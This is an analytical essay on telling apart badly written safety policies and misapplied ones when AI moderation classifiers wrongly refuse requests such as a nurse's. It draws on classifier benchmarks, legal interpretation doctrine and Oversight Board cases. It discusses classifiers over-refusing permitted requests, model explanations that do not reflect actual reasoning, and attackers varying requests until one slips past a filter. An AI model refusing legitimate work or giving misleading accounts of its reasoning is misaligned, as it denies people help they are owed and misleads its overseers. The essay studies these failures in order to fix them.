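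A classifier trained under a single policy can do well by learning what usually gets blocked. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by training a 9-billion-parameter model on the same posts under contradictory policies. A post might break a strict hate-speech policy but comply with a permissive one, so the model had to use the policy text to label it correctly both times. For each of seven subjects, they wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions. For some subjects, they also made small changes to the definitions, such as removing one group from the list of those protected.

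This training works only if each policy gives a clear answer. To find unclear wording, the researchers used a procedure they call binocular labelling:

1. The writers draft a policy, and a language model rewrites it in different words with the same meaning.
2. A moderation tool built on GPT-4 labels the same posts under each version.
3. People review only the posts with conflicting labels and decide which label is more faithful to the original draft.
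4. The writers revise the draft to clear up what caused the conflicts, and repeat the process until the two sets of labels agree with an F1 above 0.9.

A safety team could use the same procedure to find weak spots in its own policy. The procedure resembles having a panel of readers apply the policy, except that a single reader applies different wordings of it. It doesn't reveal mistakes that the tool makes under both wordings, just as a panel doesn't reveal mistakes that all its readers share.

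The researchers tested CoPE on posts and policy variations that they had kept out of its training.

| Subject | CoPE precision | CoPE F1 | GPT-4o F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89% | 91% | 87% |
| Toxic speech | 93% | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 96% | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 83% | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 69% | 73% | 30% |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that broke the policy. CoPE's precision in the harassment test was 69 percent, so 31 percent of its flags were false positives by the policy's text. The share of false positives would probably be higher in ordinary traffic, where violations are usually rarer.

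The test policies came from the same families as the training policies, and the labels came from the same process, which may have favoured CoPE. On an outside hate-speech dataset, CoPE tied with GPT-4o at 84 percent. Chakrabarti and colleagues also don't report a paired score, so their results show that CoPE labelled accurately under many policies, but not how often its verdict changed when it should have.

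*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding et al., 2026) uses a similar method for classifiers that monitor AI agents. Some of its training examples change a permission, threshold or exception in the policy while keeping the agent's actions the same, and others change the actions under the same policy. The paper's 4-billion-parameter model was right 89.3 percent of the time on the paper's own test but 71.8 percent on DynaBench, the test released with DynaGuard. DynaGuard-8B was right 64.1 percent of the time on the AdaGuard test and 80.1 percent on DynaBench. Each model did much better on the kind of policy it had trained on, so a team can't assume that a published score will hold for its own rules.

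### What 46.3 percent means

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard describes a test in which a model reads several policies at once and gets credit for an input only if it matches the reference label under every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3 percent, the smaller one 43.6 percent, and GPT-5's reasoning version 43.2 percent. OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner scored 52.2 percent.

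As with SafePyramid's exact-match scores, the error rate for single decisions is probably lower than these figures suggest. If the larger model has the same accuracy a under each of n policies, and its errors are independent, then

aⁿ = 0.463.

OpenAI doesn't give n, but the formula shows how much it matters:

| Policies per input | Error rate for a single decision |
|---|---|
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 7% |
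| 20 | 4% |

Errors probably aren't independent. If they cluster on difficult inputs, the error rate for single decisions is higher than the table shows. With ten policies, it could be from about 5 percent, if no input has more than one error, to 54 percent, if every input with an error is misclassified under all ten.

Even the best system in this test made at least one implementation error on nearly half of the inputs, which is a good reason not to assume that a given refusal follows the policy. But the figure includes violations the model missed as well as harmless content it flagged, and some reference labels may be debatable, so it can't show what fraction of unwanted refusals are the classifier's fault.

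### Bluesky's 177 rules

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, studied how models apply the policy of Bluesky, a social network. They labelled 4,000 posts by hand and gave the models either instructions from the written policy or examples of Bluesky's past decisions. On a random sample of posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 0.60 with instructions and 0.59 with examples, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. Only 2.7 percent of those posts were unsafe, so these scores depend on about 27 posts. With the full written policy, Gemini's precision was 0.55, so nearly half of its flags were wrong according to the human labels.

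The researchers also asked models to quote the parts of the policy that supported their verdicts on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had moderated. The policy has 177 rules, counting its definitions, principles and detailed instructions. Gemma 4 never cited 50.3 percent of them, Qwen3.5 never cited 47.5 percent, and 40.1 percent were cited by neither model. Some of those rules may not have applied to any of the posts. To find out whether a model ignores a rule, a team would have to change the rule and submit posts that it covers.

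When Gemma and Qwen gave a post the same label, they cited similar rules, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between how often each model cited each rule. When their labels differed, the correlation fell to 0.58. For posts that Gemma called rude and Qwen called safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen cited the exceptions. This looks like how readers disagree when a rule is unclear. Two of the researchers judged which model had decided better, and they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.27). But we can't tell from the citations whether Qwen allowed a post because of the exception or decided to allow it first and then cited the exception.

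When Majumdar and colleagues gave the models more or less of the policy, between 95 and 96 percent of verdicts stayed the same. The extra text explained the same policy and mostly didn't call for different verdicts, so this stability isn't a failure to follow the rules. The study doesn't show how the models would respond to a real change of policy.

They did replace Llama Guard 4's built-in list of harms with Bluesky's policy. Using its own list, the model flagged 15.3 percent of a set of posts from verified organisations, though the human reviewers considered none of the posts unsafe. Using Bluesky's policy, it flagged 4.5 percent. The new text clearly had an effect, but the general-purpose model from which Meta had built Llama Guard flagged only 2.0 percent under the same policy.

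### Whether the classifier's stated reasons can settle it

CoPE outputs only a label, while gpt-oss-safeguard also writes out its reasoning, but that reasoning may not show why it refused the baker. OpenAI advertises access to the reasoning as a source of "increased trust in policy decisions". However, it didn't train the models to produce any particular kind of reasoning, and it warns in its technical report that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model is supposed to apply.

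Feng and colleagues face the same problem. They point out that the explanations their model learns to write aren't verified accounts of its internal computation. Their reinforcement learning rewards a correct verdict in the right format, whether or not the explanation is true.

Stated reasons are still useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, on average, a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict its behaviour. But about 7 percent of explanations from leading models, and 15 percent from two small ones, were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong. Reasoning also doesn't always improve the verdict. In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), turning reasoning on raised F1 from 0.72 to 0.83 under a custom policy for a game, but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 under one for film.

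If the classifier cites the organism rule when it refuses the baker, that is evidence that the rule played a part, and the team knows which sentence to change first. They can delete it and submit the request again. If the classifier still refuses but now cites a rule about food safety, the organism rule wasn't necessary for the refusal. It may still have contributed, because either rule may be enough to produce a refusal on its own. Deleting both rules would show whether the refusal depends on them at all.

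### Why the test costs more for a trained classifier

The experiment takes only a few edits and some repeated runs if the model reads its policy at each request. But if the team trained the classifier on a constitution, they have to retrain it before the exception can have any effect. This is presumably also true of the classifier in *Iris Content Guard* (2026), which receives no policy when it sorts content.

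The retrained classifier might allow the nurse's question for a reason unrelated to the new exception. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite research in which moderation classifiers of similar accuracy labelled the same content differently because of minor choices during development. A careful team would therefore also retrain a classifier on the unchanged constitution for comparison. If only the classifier trained with the exception allows the question, the exception is probably the reason, although several training runs of each would be stronger evidence. Few teams will do all this for one complaint, though they might if hospitals sent a hundred.

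The team can get part of the answer with less work by keeping the rule and rewording the request. The nurse's question could become "What does it mean if the laboratory found bacteria in a patient's blood?" The organism rule covers this version as much as the original. If the classifier blocks only the version containing "culture", the word is probably responsible. If it blocks both, the team can rule out that word as the sole cause, but they still won't know whether the classifier would follow a clinical exception.

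## How courts separate a bad rule from a bad application

After tests show that the rule's wording caused the nurse's refusal, the team may still argue about whose mistake it was. A policy writer could say that any sensible reader would have known the rule wasn't about hospitals. An engineer could reply that the classifier has to apply the rule as written. Judges and legal philosophers have long had the same argument, and courts have procedures for deciding which faults a judge may correct and which only the legislature can.

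### Why general rules misfire

Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws sometimes give the wrong result because lawmakers have to write in general terms, and on some subjects no general statement is right in every case. Lawmakers write for the usual case, knowing that exceptions will arise. When one does, a judge should decide as the lawmaker would have if present. Aristotle called this correction equity, and did not consider the need for it a fault in the law or the lawmaker.

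The legal scholar Frederick Schauer described the problem more exactly in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). People make a rule about a category because the category usually goes with something they care about. A restaurant bans dogs because dogs tend to annoy diners. The ban is over-inclusive, since it keeps out a quiet guide dog, and under-inclusive, since it lets in a screaming child. The organism rule has both defects. It covers the nurse, who is no threat, but not someone who wants to extract ricin from castor beans, because ricin is a poison, not an organism.

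In 1958, H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule against vehicles in a park. An ordinary car is in the rule's core and is clearly excluded. Roller skates and bicycles are in the penumbra, where the words don't settle the matter and a judge has to consider what the law ought to be. Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Hart was answering the legal realists, who doubted that rules settle much. Hart thought they had drawn this lesson from difficult appeals, which are a poor sample of how law works. Karl Llewellyn, himself a realist, admitted this and said that litigated cases are to other disputes as homicidal mania is to normal life. A safety team that reads only complaints has a similarly skewed sample and may conclude that its policy is vaguer than it is.

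Lon Fuller replied with a counterexample from the supposedly easy core. Some patriots want to mount a military truck in perfect working order on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller doubted that the rule excluded it, or even that it counted as a "vehicle" for this rule. He argued that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing what it is for.

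The teacher's question about how laboratories identify bacteria is in the penumbra, like the bicycle, because it is unclear whether the rule's words cover it. The nurse's question is like the truck, since the rule's words cover it but its purpose does not. The baker is like a walker whom the park keeper turns away for wearing driving gloves, even though the rule does not cover walkers.

### Who is at fault depends on how one reads

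The dispute between Hart and Fuller affects the diagnosis because a specification error occurs when the policy, *correctly applied*, gives an unwanted result. If correct application means following the ordinary meaning of the words, the classifier was right to refuse the nurse, and the policy writers should fix the rule. If it means reading the words in light of their purpose, the rule never covered the nurse, and the refusal is an implementation error.

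Experiments on the classifier can't settle how its policy should be read. The developer has to decide that, and give the same instructions to the classifier and to whoever reviews its mistakes. Otherwise the policy writers can blame the classifier for being too literal, the engineers can blame the writers for being careless, and each side can cite a respectable theory of law.

Tamanaha (2008), in *Revisting Hart v. Fuller*, saw a strong consensus among legal theorists on Hart's side. Some judges go further than Hart did. According to *A Supreme Court Admiralty Case Sheds Light on a Longstanding Debate* (Justia's Verdict, 2012), Justice Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner concluded in *Reading Law* that the park rule bans even ambulances, because an ambulance is a vehicle in the word's common meaning. They thought the legislature should write the exception.

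Schauer points out that by "purpose" Fuller meant the purpose a reasonable person would see in a reasonable law, which may differ from what its drafters had in mind. Suppose the writers of the organism rule had chosen to block nurses as a safety margin. A reader who followed Fuller might still overrule them and answer the nurse, because refusing someone at a bedside looks unreasonable. A developer that wants its classifier to read for purpose should therefore write the purpose down, including any safety margin.

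### Questions of law and questions of fact

Appeal courts in the United States decide questions of law afresh, or "de novo", with no deference to the trial judge. They overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only if these are "clearly erroneous", meaning that the appeal judges have a definite and firm conviction that the trial judge made a mistake.

In *Pullman-Standard v. Swint* (1982), Black workers at a railway-car factory in Alabama argued that its seniority system was discriminatory. The system was lawful unless it resulted from an intention to discriminate, and the trial judge found no such intention. The appeal court weighed the evidence itself and disagreed. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the appeal court because intent is a question of fact. The appeal court could correct the trial judge's legal mistakes, such as treating one union's motives as irrelevant, but it then had to send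 the case back for new findings.

The distinction between errors of law and errors of fact doesn't quite match the one between a bad rule and a bad application. When appeal judges correct an error of law, they are usually saying that the trial judge misunderstood the law, not that the law is bad. A classifier could refuse the baker because it interprets "disease-causing organisms" as all microbes, which is like an error of law, or because it mistakes a sourdough starter for a culture of anthrax, which is like an error of fact. Both are implementation errors, but the legal distinction is still useful because the repairs differ. A definition in the prompt or the training data may fix the first mistake, while the second requires a classifier that is better at recognizing ordinary baking materials.

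Many disputes raise a "mixed question" of law and fact, in which the facts and the legal rule are settled and the court must decide whether those facts satisfy the rule. In *Not Shaken, Not Stirred*, Newman (2026), a federal appeal judge, counts four approaches that American courts have taken to reviewing the answers to these questions. Newman also calls the word "mixed" misleading, because law and fact stay separate.

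The Supreme Court chose among these approaches in the bankruptcy case *U.S. Bank v. Village at Lakeridge* (2018). A company needed a creditor's consent to its reorganisation plan, but consent from an insider didn't count. One of the company's officers sold a $2.76 million claim against it for $5,000 to Robert Rabkin, a retired surgeon with whom the officer had a romantic relationship, and Rabkin consented. Whether Rabkin was an insider depended on three questions:

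1. What is the legal test for an insider? The lower courts asked, among other things, whether the buyer and seller had dealt with each other as strangers would.
2. What happened between the two of them?
3. Did what happened meet the test?

The first question is legal and the second factual. The third mixes the two, and the Court held that the standard of review depends on whether answering it takes "primarily legal or factual work". Some mixed questions require judges to spell out what a broad legal standard means, and appeal courts should usually answer those afresh. Others depend on facts that "utterly resist generalization", a phrase of Scalia's quoted in the opinion (SCOTUSblog, *Justices approve deferential review of bankruptcy-court determinations on “insider” status*). Whether Rabkin bought the claim as a stranger would was a primarily factual question, so the bankruptcy judge's answer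 stood.

Four justices joined the main opinion but worried that the Court had assumed the legal test without examining it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for them, noted that under a different test, the third question might have needed more legal work and the standard of review might have changed. Safety teams can skip the same step when they measure how accurately a classifier applies "help identifying" before asking whether those are the right words.

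Newman doubts that the amount of factual work should matter, because applying a broad standard to particular facts always refines it, which sounds like a legal task. Newman suggests that appeal courts may decide afresh when they want a clear rule for the future. They do so for probable cause, because the police need to know when they may search, but they usually defer on negligence, because nobody expects to define reasonable care for every situation.

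That suggestion works well for a safety policy. Teachers will keep asking how laboratories identify bacteria, so the policy writers should decide once whether the policy allows that question and record the decision. A rambling conversation about jars in a warm cupboard could be about pickles or pathogens, and the details that settle which may never recur, so reviewers can leave the classifier's verdict alone unless it is plainly wrong.

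The standard also affects how many errors a team will count. The auditor in the Reddit study applied a deferential one, asking whether the rules could support a decision. Reviewers who decide each case afresh and count every difference as an error will find more errors in the same log.

Appeal judges defer to trial judges partly because trial judges have seen the witnesses. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented in *Pullman-Standard* partly because the trial judge lacked this advantage. The judge had heard only two witnesses on the issue, and the other evidence was 139 exhibits that the appeal judges could read for themselves. A classifier always works from a written record. A human reviewer who has the whole conversation therefore has little reason to defer to the classifier on what the user meant, though a reviewer who has only the user's complaint may be missing evidence that the classifier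 had.

Marshall also objected to sending the workers back for another trial eleven years after they had sued. Retrying a request is much easier with a classifier that reads its policy each time. After correcting a definition, the team should resubmit the request instead of assuming that the new definition fixes the refusal, because the classifier may have made a second mistake that the first one hid.

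### Attacking a rule and attacking one use of it

In American constitutional law, a person can argue that a law is invalid in itself (a facial challenge) or that it is invalid in their situation (an as-applied challenge).

In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law that let judges jail defendants before trial for being dangerous, reversing an appeals court that had struck down that power. The Court wrote that a facial challenge succeeds only if there is "no set of circumstances" in which the law would be valid. Marquette University Law School's *Facial v. As Applied Challenges* calls this standard extremely rigorous.

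Almost any safety rule would pass this test. The organism rule would, because it blocks requests for help growing anthrax. A rule against every question about biology would also pass, since some of those questions come from people who want weapons. Only a rule with no legitimate use would fail, and hardly any developer will write one.

The Supreme Court often applies other tests. In a memorandum in *Janklow v. Planned Parenthood* (1996), Justice John Paul Stevens dismissed the "no set of circumstances" sentence as a "rhetorical flourish". In *Fact and Fiction About Facial Challenges* (2011), Fallon examined every case from six of the Court's terms between 1984 and 2009. In each term the Court decided more facial than as-applied challenges, although the justices kept describing facial challenges as rare. Facial challenges succeeded 44 percent of the time and as-applied challenges 38 percent.

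Fallon's explanation is that many constitutional tests examine the law as a whole. His later article, *Facial Challenges, Saving Constructions, and Statutory Severability* (2020), gives the example of an Oklahoma law that barred young men, but not young women, from buying weak beer. The state argued that young men were more likely to drink and drive. The Court struck the law down for all young men, including any who would have driven drunk, because sex was too poor a predictor of drunk driving. A test of how well a rule fits its purpose suits a safety policy better than *Salerno* does. A ban on all biology questions would do badly on such a test unless the developer could show that no narrower rule would work.

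Fallon also argues that the contrast is a matter of degree. Every challenge starts with somebody who says a law can't be enforced against them, and the reason the court accepts determines how far the ruling extends. Fallon imagines a girl sentenced to life without parole for possessing marijuana. She had turned sixteen the day before, had no criminal record, was an honour student, had suffered abuse, and had bought the drug for her father at his request. A ruling that relies on all five facts will help almost nobody else, while one that relies only on her age will protect every defendant under eighteen.

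Policy writers face the same choice when they decide why the nurse should get an answer. One possible reason is that nurses are trained professionals, which supports an exception for clinicians. Another is that explaining a patient's test result gives a weapon-maker nothing useful, which supports an exception that also covers the patient and family. The writers should choose the reason before they draft the exception.

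Facial and as-applied challenges both correspond to specification errors. Someone who brings an as-applied challenge accepts that the law covers their conduct and argues that it shouldn't be allowed to. The nurse's complaint is of this kind. The baker would make the narrower argument that the rule doesn't cover sourdough, which is a claim of implementation error.

| Refused request | Nearest legal argument | Who should act |
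|---|---|---|
| Baker | "The law doesn't cover what I did." | Engineers correct the classifier |
| Teacher | "The law can bear a narrower reading, and that reading is better." | Policy writers choose a reading |
| Nurse | "The law covers me, but it shouldn't." | Policy writers change the rule |

Lawyers still find the boundary between the two kinds of challenge hard to apply. *The Persistent and Muddy Dispute* (Wilson, 2026) describes litigants who want to contest only their own treatment, but whose cases fall under tests for judging the whole law. They have to bring a broader challenge that may have no chance of success. A complaints process could put users in the same position. If the only remedy is to rewrite the organism rule for everyone, the nurse has to justify a much bigger change than the case requires.

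### When a judge may repair a rule

Judges can repair a law without changing its words by adopting a reading that the words can plausibly bear, which lawyers call a saving construction. In a case from Fallon's 2020 article, a union handed out leaflets urging shoppers to boycott a mall, and the mall's owner invoked a statute against threatening or coercing people in business. The Supreme Court read "threaten" and "coerce" as not covering peaceful leaflets, to avoid a conflict with freedom of speech. A saving construction could help the teacher, because "help identifying" has a narrower reading, but not the nurse, because the words plainly cover the nurse's question.

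American courts can also cut the invalid part out of a law and enforce the rest, which they call severance. Fallon stresses that this isn't interpretation. The court has already worked out what the law means and found that part of it violates the constitution, which ranks above it. A safety policy has an equivalent only if it ranks a statement of purpose above its individual rules. Without one, no higher-ranking text justifies a classifier's decision to exempt the nurse from the organism rule.

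The absurdity doctrine goes further by letting a judge depart from clear words when following them would produce a result so unreasonable that the legislature can't have wanted it. The classic example is an old law of Bologna that severely punished anyone who drew blood in the streets. Commentators agreed that it didn't apply to a surgeon who opened a vein to treat a person who had collapsed there. The U.S. Supreme Court cited this example in 1868 when it held that a sheriff was not guilty of obstructing the mail when he arrested a mail carrier on a murder charge.

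The surgeon's case is much like the nurse's, and few people would want either of them stopped. But in a 2003 article, *The Absurdity Doctrine*, the legal scholar John Manning argued that judges should give up the doctrine. Laws come out of bargaining, so a clause that looks senseless may be what one group demanded in return for its votes, and a judge who corrects it may undo the compromise that got the law passed. Judges can seldom tell whether an odd result was an oversight or part of the deal. Manning thought they could handle most of the troubling cases by reading words in context, with the background conventions that lawyers take for granted, and by applying the constitution.

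Safety policies involve less bargaining than statutes, but Manning's worry still applies. Blocking the exam question about giraffes looks as absurd as prosecuting the surgeon, yet Anthropic had intended blocks of that kind. A classifier that applied its own absurdity doctrine would have allowed the giraffe question and many other biology questions. Each exception would have looked sensible, but together they would have undone Anthropic's decision.

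### Three conditions for reading words in

English judges have a stricter test for correcting a text. It comes from *Inco Europe Ltd and Others v. First Choice Distribution* (2000), a decision of the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court. In a lawsuit over a lost shipment of nickel, one of the defendants wanted the claim to go to arbitration. The trial judge refused to halt the lawsuit, and the defendant appealed. The claimants replied that no appeal was possible.

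The literal wording of the statute supported them. When Parliament passed the Arbitration Act in 1996, it also replaced a clause in an older act that listed limits on appeals. The new clause barred appeals from any High Court decision under the relevant part of the 1996 act, except as that part provided. The section on halting lawsuits didn't mention appeals, so the clause seemed to bar appeals from decisions under it.

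Lord Nicholls, with whom the other four judges agreed, concluded that the drafter had made a mistake. The old clause had only repeated restrictions found elsewhere. When the drafter of the 1996 act wanted to restrict appeals, they said so openly in the relevant section. Parliament had labelled the new clause a "consequential" amendment, meaning one that only tidied up after the main changes. In the official reports and consultation papers that led to the act, nobody had proposed abolishing this right of appeal. The Lords therefore read extra words into the clause so that it applied only to decisions under sections that dealt with appeals.

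Before adding, removing or replacing words, Lord Nicholls held, a court must be "abundantly sure" of three things:

1. what the provision was for;
2. that the drafter and Parliament failed, by inadvertence, to give effect to that purpose;
3. what Parliament would have enacted in substance, though not necessarily in exact words, if it had noticed the error.

Lord Nicholls called the third condition crucial, because a judge who has to guess at the missing provision is making law. Even when all three conditions are met, a court may have to leave the text unchanged if the correction is too large, or if the subject calls for strict reading, as criminal law does.

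### The nurse's request under the *Inco Europe* test

The first condition is easy to meet if the policy writers recorded that the organism rule exists to keep the model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Without a record, that purpose is only a likely guess. The writers may also have wanted to prevent accidents in home laboratories, which would make the rule's purpose wider than it seems.

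The second condition needs evidence that blocking nurses was an oversight. Notes showing that the writers discussed only weapons would help, and so would a list of approved examples that included hospital work. If a note showed that they had considered hospitals and accepted the refusals for now, the second condition would not be met, because the rule would be working as they intended. The drafter in *Inco Europe* knew what the clause should achieve and chose the wrong words, whereas the writers of the organism rule may never have thought about hospitals. An omission like that is closer to Aristotle's problem than to a wording mistake, and it makes the third condition harder to meet, because writers who never considered a case have left no view on how to treat it.

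They might have adopted any of several repairs, with different results:

| Possible repair | Nurse who can't prove their job | Patient asking about their own result | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow questions about diagnosing or treating a patient | Allow | Allow | Still unclear |
| Allow those questions only from verified clinicians | Block | Block | Still unclear |
| Replace "identifying" with "selecting" | Allow | Allow | Allow |

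The *Inco Europe* test requires only the substance of the missing provision, but even that is uncertain here, because a reasonable biology rule might not let a nurse ask what a positive blood culture means. As the second repair shows, Anthropic knowingly blocked honest penetration testers whom it couldn't verify, and the writers of a biology rule might have been just as cautious. A classifier applying Lord Nicholls's test should therefore refuse the nurse, and the policy writers should add the exception.

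They can also write down in advance which gaps the classifier may fill, which Parliament could not do. A line such as "if a rule would block ordinary patient care, allow the request and report it" satisfies all three conditions for the cases it covers. The authors have then made the exception themselves, even though they haven't foreseen every request it will apply to.

### What courts have and classifiers lack

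Judges who read words into a statute work under restraints that make the power safer. They hear from both sides, so somebody has a reason to point out what a new exception would let through. In a conversation with a chatbot, only the user is present, and the people who might suffer from a biological weapon have no advocate. The user may also be lying about being a nurse, and usually nobody can check. (Civil-law courts have a doctrine against the abuse of rights for people who invoke a right for an improper end.)

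Judges also publish their reasons, which other judges can criticise and a legislature can overrule. Lord Nicholls, for example, set out each piece of evidence that the drafter had made a mistake. A classifier that outputs only a score gives no reasons to review, and a model's written reasoning is an unreliable substitute for a judge's.

Drafting history was decisive in *Inco Europe*, but a classifier normally has none. If a model reads its policy at each request, the developer could add drafting notes to the prompt, though this would slow the model somewhat. If a classifier is trained from a constitution, the labelling model or human labellers interpret the rules when they label the training examples, so they need to be told each rule's purpose.

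The consequences of a mistake also differ. If a judge invents a bad exception, later litigants have to find it, pay lawyers and persuade another judge to follow it. With a classifier, attackers can send thousands of variations of a request until one gets through, then share the wording.

Judges sometimes repair statutes because legislatures are slow and have other business. A classifier's developer can change a policy in an afternoon, at least where the classifier reads the policy at each request, so there is much less reason to let whoever applies the rule rewrite it.

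### Reading for purpose or revising quickly

One argument for letting classifiers interpret rules by purpose is that a literal reading turns away people the rule was not meant to stop. No list of exceptions will be complete, and revising the rule next week does little for a nurse with a patient waiting now. Reading for purpose can also catch dangerous requests that the rule's wording misses, such as the one about ricin. Models already lean this way, as He and colleagues found before they added legal canons to the prompts, so developers who ask for a literal reading may not get one.

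On the other hand, a literal classifier is easier to diagnose. If it refuses the nurse, the fault is in the policy's wording, and the policy writers will hear about it. If it quietly makes an exception, they may not learn that their rule is too broad until another model or version applies it differently. A literal classifier is also harder for attackers to manipulate, because a moving story about a hospital can't change what the words cover. And it leaves decisions about acceptable risk to people who can be held accountable for them.

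How fast the developer can revise the rule matters a great deal. Let n be the number of harmless requests that a literal classifier wrongly refuses each day, m the number of harmful requests that a purpose-reading classifier wrongly answers each day, and d the days until a revised rule takes effect. With c and L again as the costs of a needless refusal and a harmful answer, reading literally costs

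d(nc − mL)

more than reading for purpose while the team waits. Suppose that 200 harmless people a day are refused, that reading for purpose lets through one harmful request every ten days, and that L is 999c. The difference is 200c − 99.9c, or about 100c a day. If the revision takes a day, that is a small price for discovering a fault in the rule. If the team has to generate new data and retrain, and this takes two months, the price is about 6,000c. But if purpose-reading let through one harmful request every four days, mL would be about 250c, and literal reading would be cheaper however long the revision took.

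Nobody has published values of n and m for a real classifier, so a developer would have to estimate them. One way is to have the classifier decide by the rule's text while a second model, given the rule's written purpose, records the verdict it would have given. Where the text leaves the answer open, as in the teacher's case, the developer can decide by the purpose, since Hart too accepted that words alone can't settle cases in the penumbra. Where the text is clear but conflicts with the purpose, the refusal stands and the developer sends the request to the policy writers the same day. In the nurse's case, the policy writers would have both verdicts and could add the missing exception without first arguing about whether the classifier had misapplied the rule.

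## How content-moderation appeals separate the two errors

Comparing each verdict with the rule's purpose will still miss some bad refusals, and users will report a few of them. Social media companies have much more experience with such complaints than AI developers do, because they have long used classifiers to enforce written rules on billions of posts. A user who appeals usually knows only that a post was removed. To diagnose the removal, a reviewer has to compare it with the rule and then compare the rule with some higher standard, but many appeal systems include only the first comparison.

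### The Oversight Board's questions

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created and funds the Oversight Board to review the company's decisions on individual posts. Users can appeal to the Board once Meta's own appeals have failed. The Board's rulings on posts bind Meta. It can also make recommendations, which Meta may reject but has to answer.

A full decision works through several separate questions. The last three come from a United Nations treaty on civil and political rights, which limits how governments may restrict speech. Meta has committed to respecting the same standards, although it isn't a government.

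| The Board's question | What a "no" suggests |
|---|---|
| Did the removal follow Meta's content policies? | Somebody or something misapplied the rule |
| Did it fit Meta's stated values, such as "Voice" and "Safety"? | The company wouldn't want this result on reflection |
| Are the rules clear and open to the public? | The rule is ambiguous, or part of it is hidden |
| Does the restriction have a legitimate aim? | The aim itself is at fault |
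| Is the restriction necessary and proportionate? | The rule is too broad, or the enforcement too crude |

After the Oversight Board finds that Meta misapplied a rule, it also examines the rule itself. One user's appeal can therefore lead the Board to criticize the rule as it applies to everyone, much as if a court had heard an as-applied and a facial challenge together.

The baker would win on the first question because the rule against "help identifying or growing disease-causing organisms" doesn't cover sourdough. The teacher's case would raise the question of clarity. The nurse's refusal follows from a clear rule with a legitimate aim, so the nurse would have to argue that the rule doesn't fit the developer's values or that a narrower one would be enough. A developer that had chosen to block nurses as a safety margin, as Anthropic did with most of biology for Fable 5, would then have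 to defend that margin. If the developer lost, the rule would be disproportionate even though it did what its writers wanted.

The Board uses the last question to judge enforcement as well as rules, so a removal can fail the proportionality test even when the Board has no complaint about the policy.

### An exception the classifier missed

In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted an image on Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered female nipples. A classifier trained to detect nudity removed the post. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* (2021), the automated system had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese at the top of the image. Facebook, as Meta was then called, prohibited photographs of uncovered female nipples but explicitly allowed them for breast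 cancer awareness.

The removal was therefore an implementation error. Facebook agreed, but only after the Board had selected the case. It restored the post in December, after the October awareness campaign had ended, and then asked the Board to drop the case because nobody still disagreed about the post. It also argued that it made no difference whether software or a person had made the decision. The Board still examined the automation. This was the useful part of the inquiry, because everyone already agreed on the outcome and only examining how the post was removed could show what needed fixing.

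The rules were also unclear. The notice to the user cited Instagram's Community Guidelines, a shorter text that allowed pictures of mastectomy scars and breastfeeding but didn't mention breast cancer awareness. The guidelines linked to Facebook's fuller Community Standards with no explanation of which text took precedence, and the Board found that this failed the test of clarity. A reviewer who had only the guidelines would have thought the removal was correct and the rule too strict, and sent the complaint to the wrong team.

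The Oversight Board recommended better detection of text in images and a continuing audit of a representative sample of automated removals. It cited both recommendations again in a later decision on the same subject, so the first ruling apparently didn't end the mistakes.

### An exception that Facebook lost

Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), has been in prison in Turkey since 1999. Facebook had designated the party and Öcalan as dangerous, and it removed posts that supported them. In January 2021, an Instagram user in the United States posted Öcalan's picture with a call to discuss ending his solitary confinement. According to the Oversight Board's *Öcalan’s isolation* (2021), an automated system flagged the post, a moderator removed it as a call to support Öcalan, and a second moderator agreed.

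While preparing its explanation for the Board, Facebook found internal guidance from 2017 that allowed people to discuss the conditions in which a designated person was being held. The company had written the guidance partly because of international concern about Öcalan, but failed to transfer it when it switched to a new review system in 2018. A copy survived in a training annex, where moderators would have had trouble finding it, and the reviewer in this case had no access to it.

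This was a transmission error, and several of the tests for diagnosing a refusal would have missed it. The second moderator's agreement meant little if both moderators had the same incomplete text. An auditor given only that text might well have defended the removal, and a larger panel could have done so unanimously.

The Board thought the removal was wrong even without the lost exception, because calling for a debate about solitary confinement isn't support for a violent group. Facebook had not publicly defined "support" when its moderators removed the post. The Board therefore asked Facebook to restore the guidance and to explain in its public policy what "support" excludes.

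Nobody knows how many other posts Facebook removed for the same reason. The company told the Board that counting them was "not technically feasible", and it didn't collect error rates for individual rules within the policy or for exceptions that appeared only in internal guidance. Because the exception was secret, users couldn't point out that moderators were ignoring it. The mistake lasted about three years and came to light because one user took an appeal as far as the Board.

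The Board also worried that three years of mistaken removals, if used as training data, could have taught Facebook's classifiers that any discussion of a prisoner's treatment breaks the rules. It recommended excluding those mistakes from the data where necessary and adding new examples that reflected the restored guidance. A safety team that finds a lost clause has the same work to do, because restoring it to the policy doesn't correct the labels that people or models have already produced without it.

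### One wrong entry in a matching bank

Meta also enforces its rules with banks of images that human reviewers have judged to be violations. Software converts each image into a string of data, called a hash, and uses it to find the same image elsewhere on the platform. It then removes the matches automatically if the bank is set to do so.

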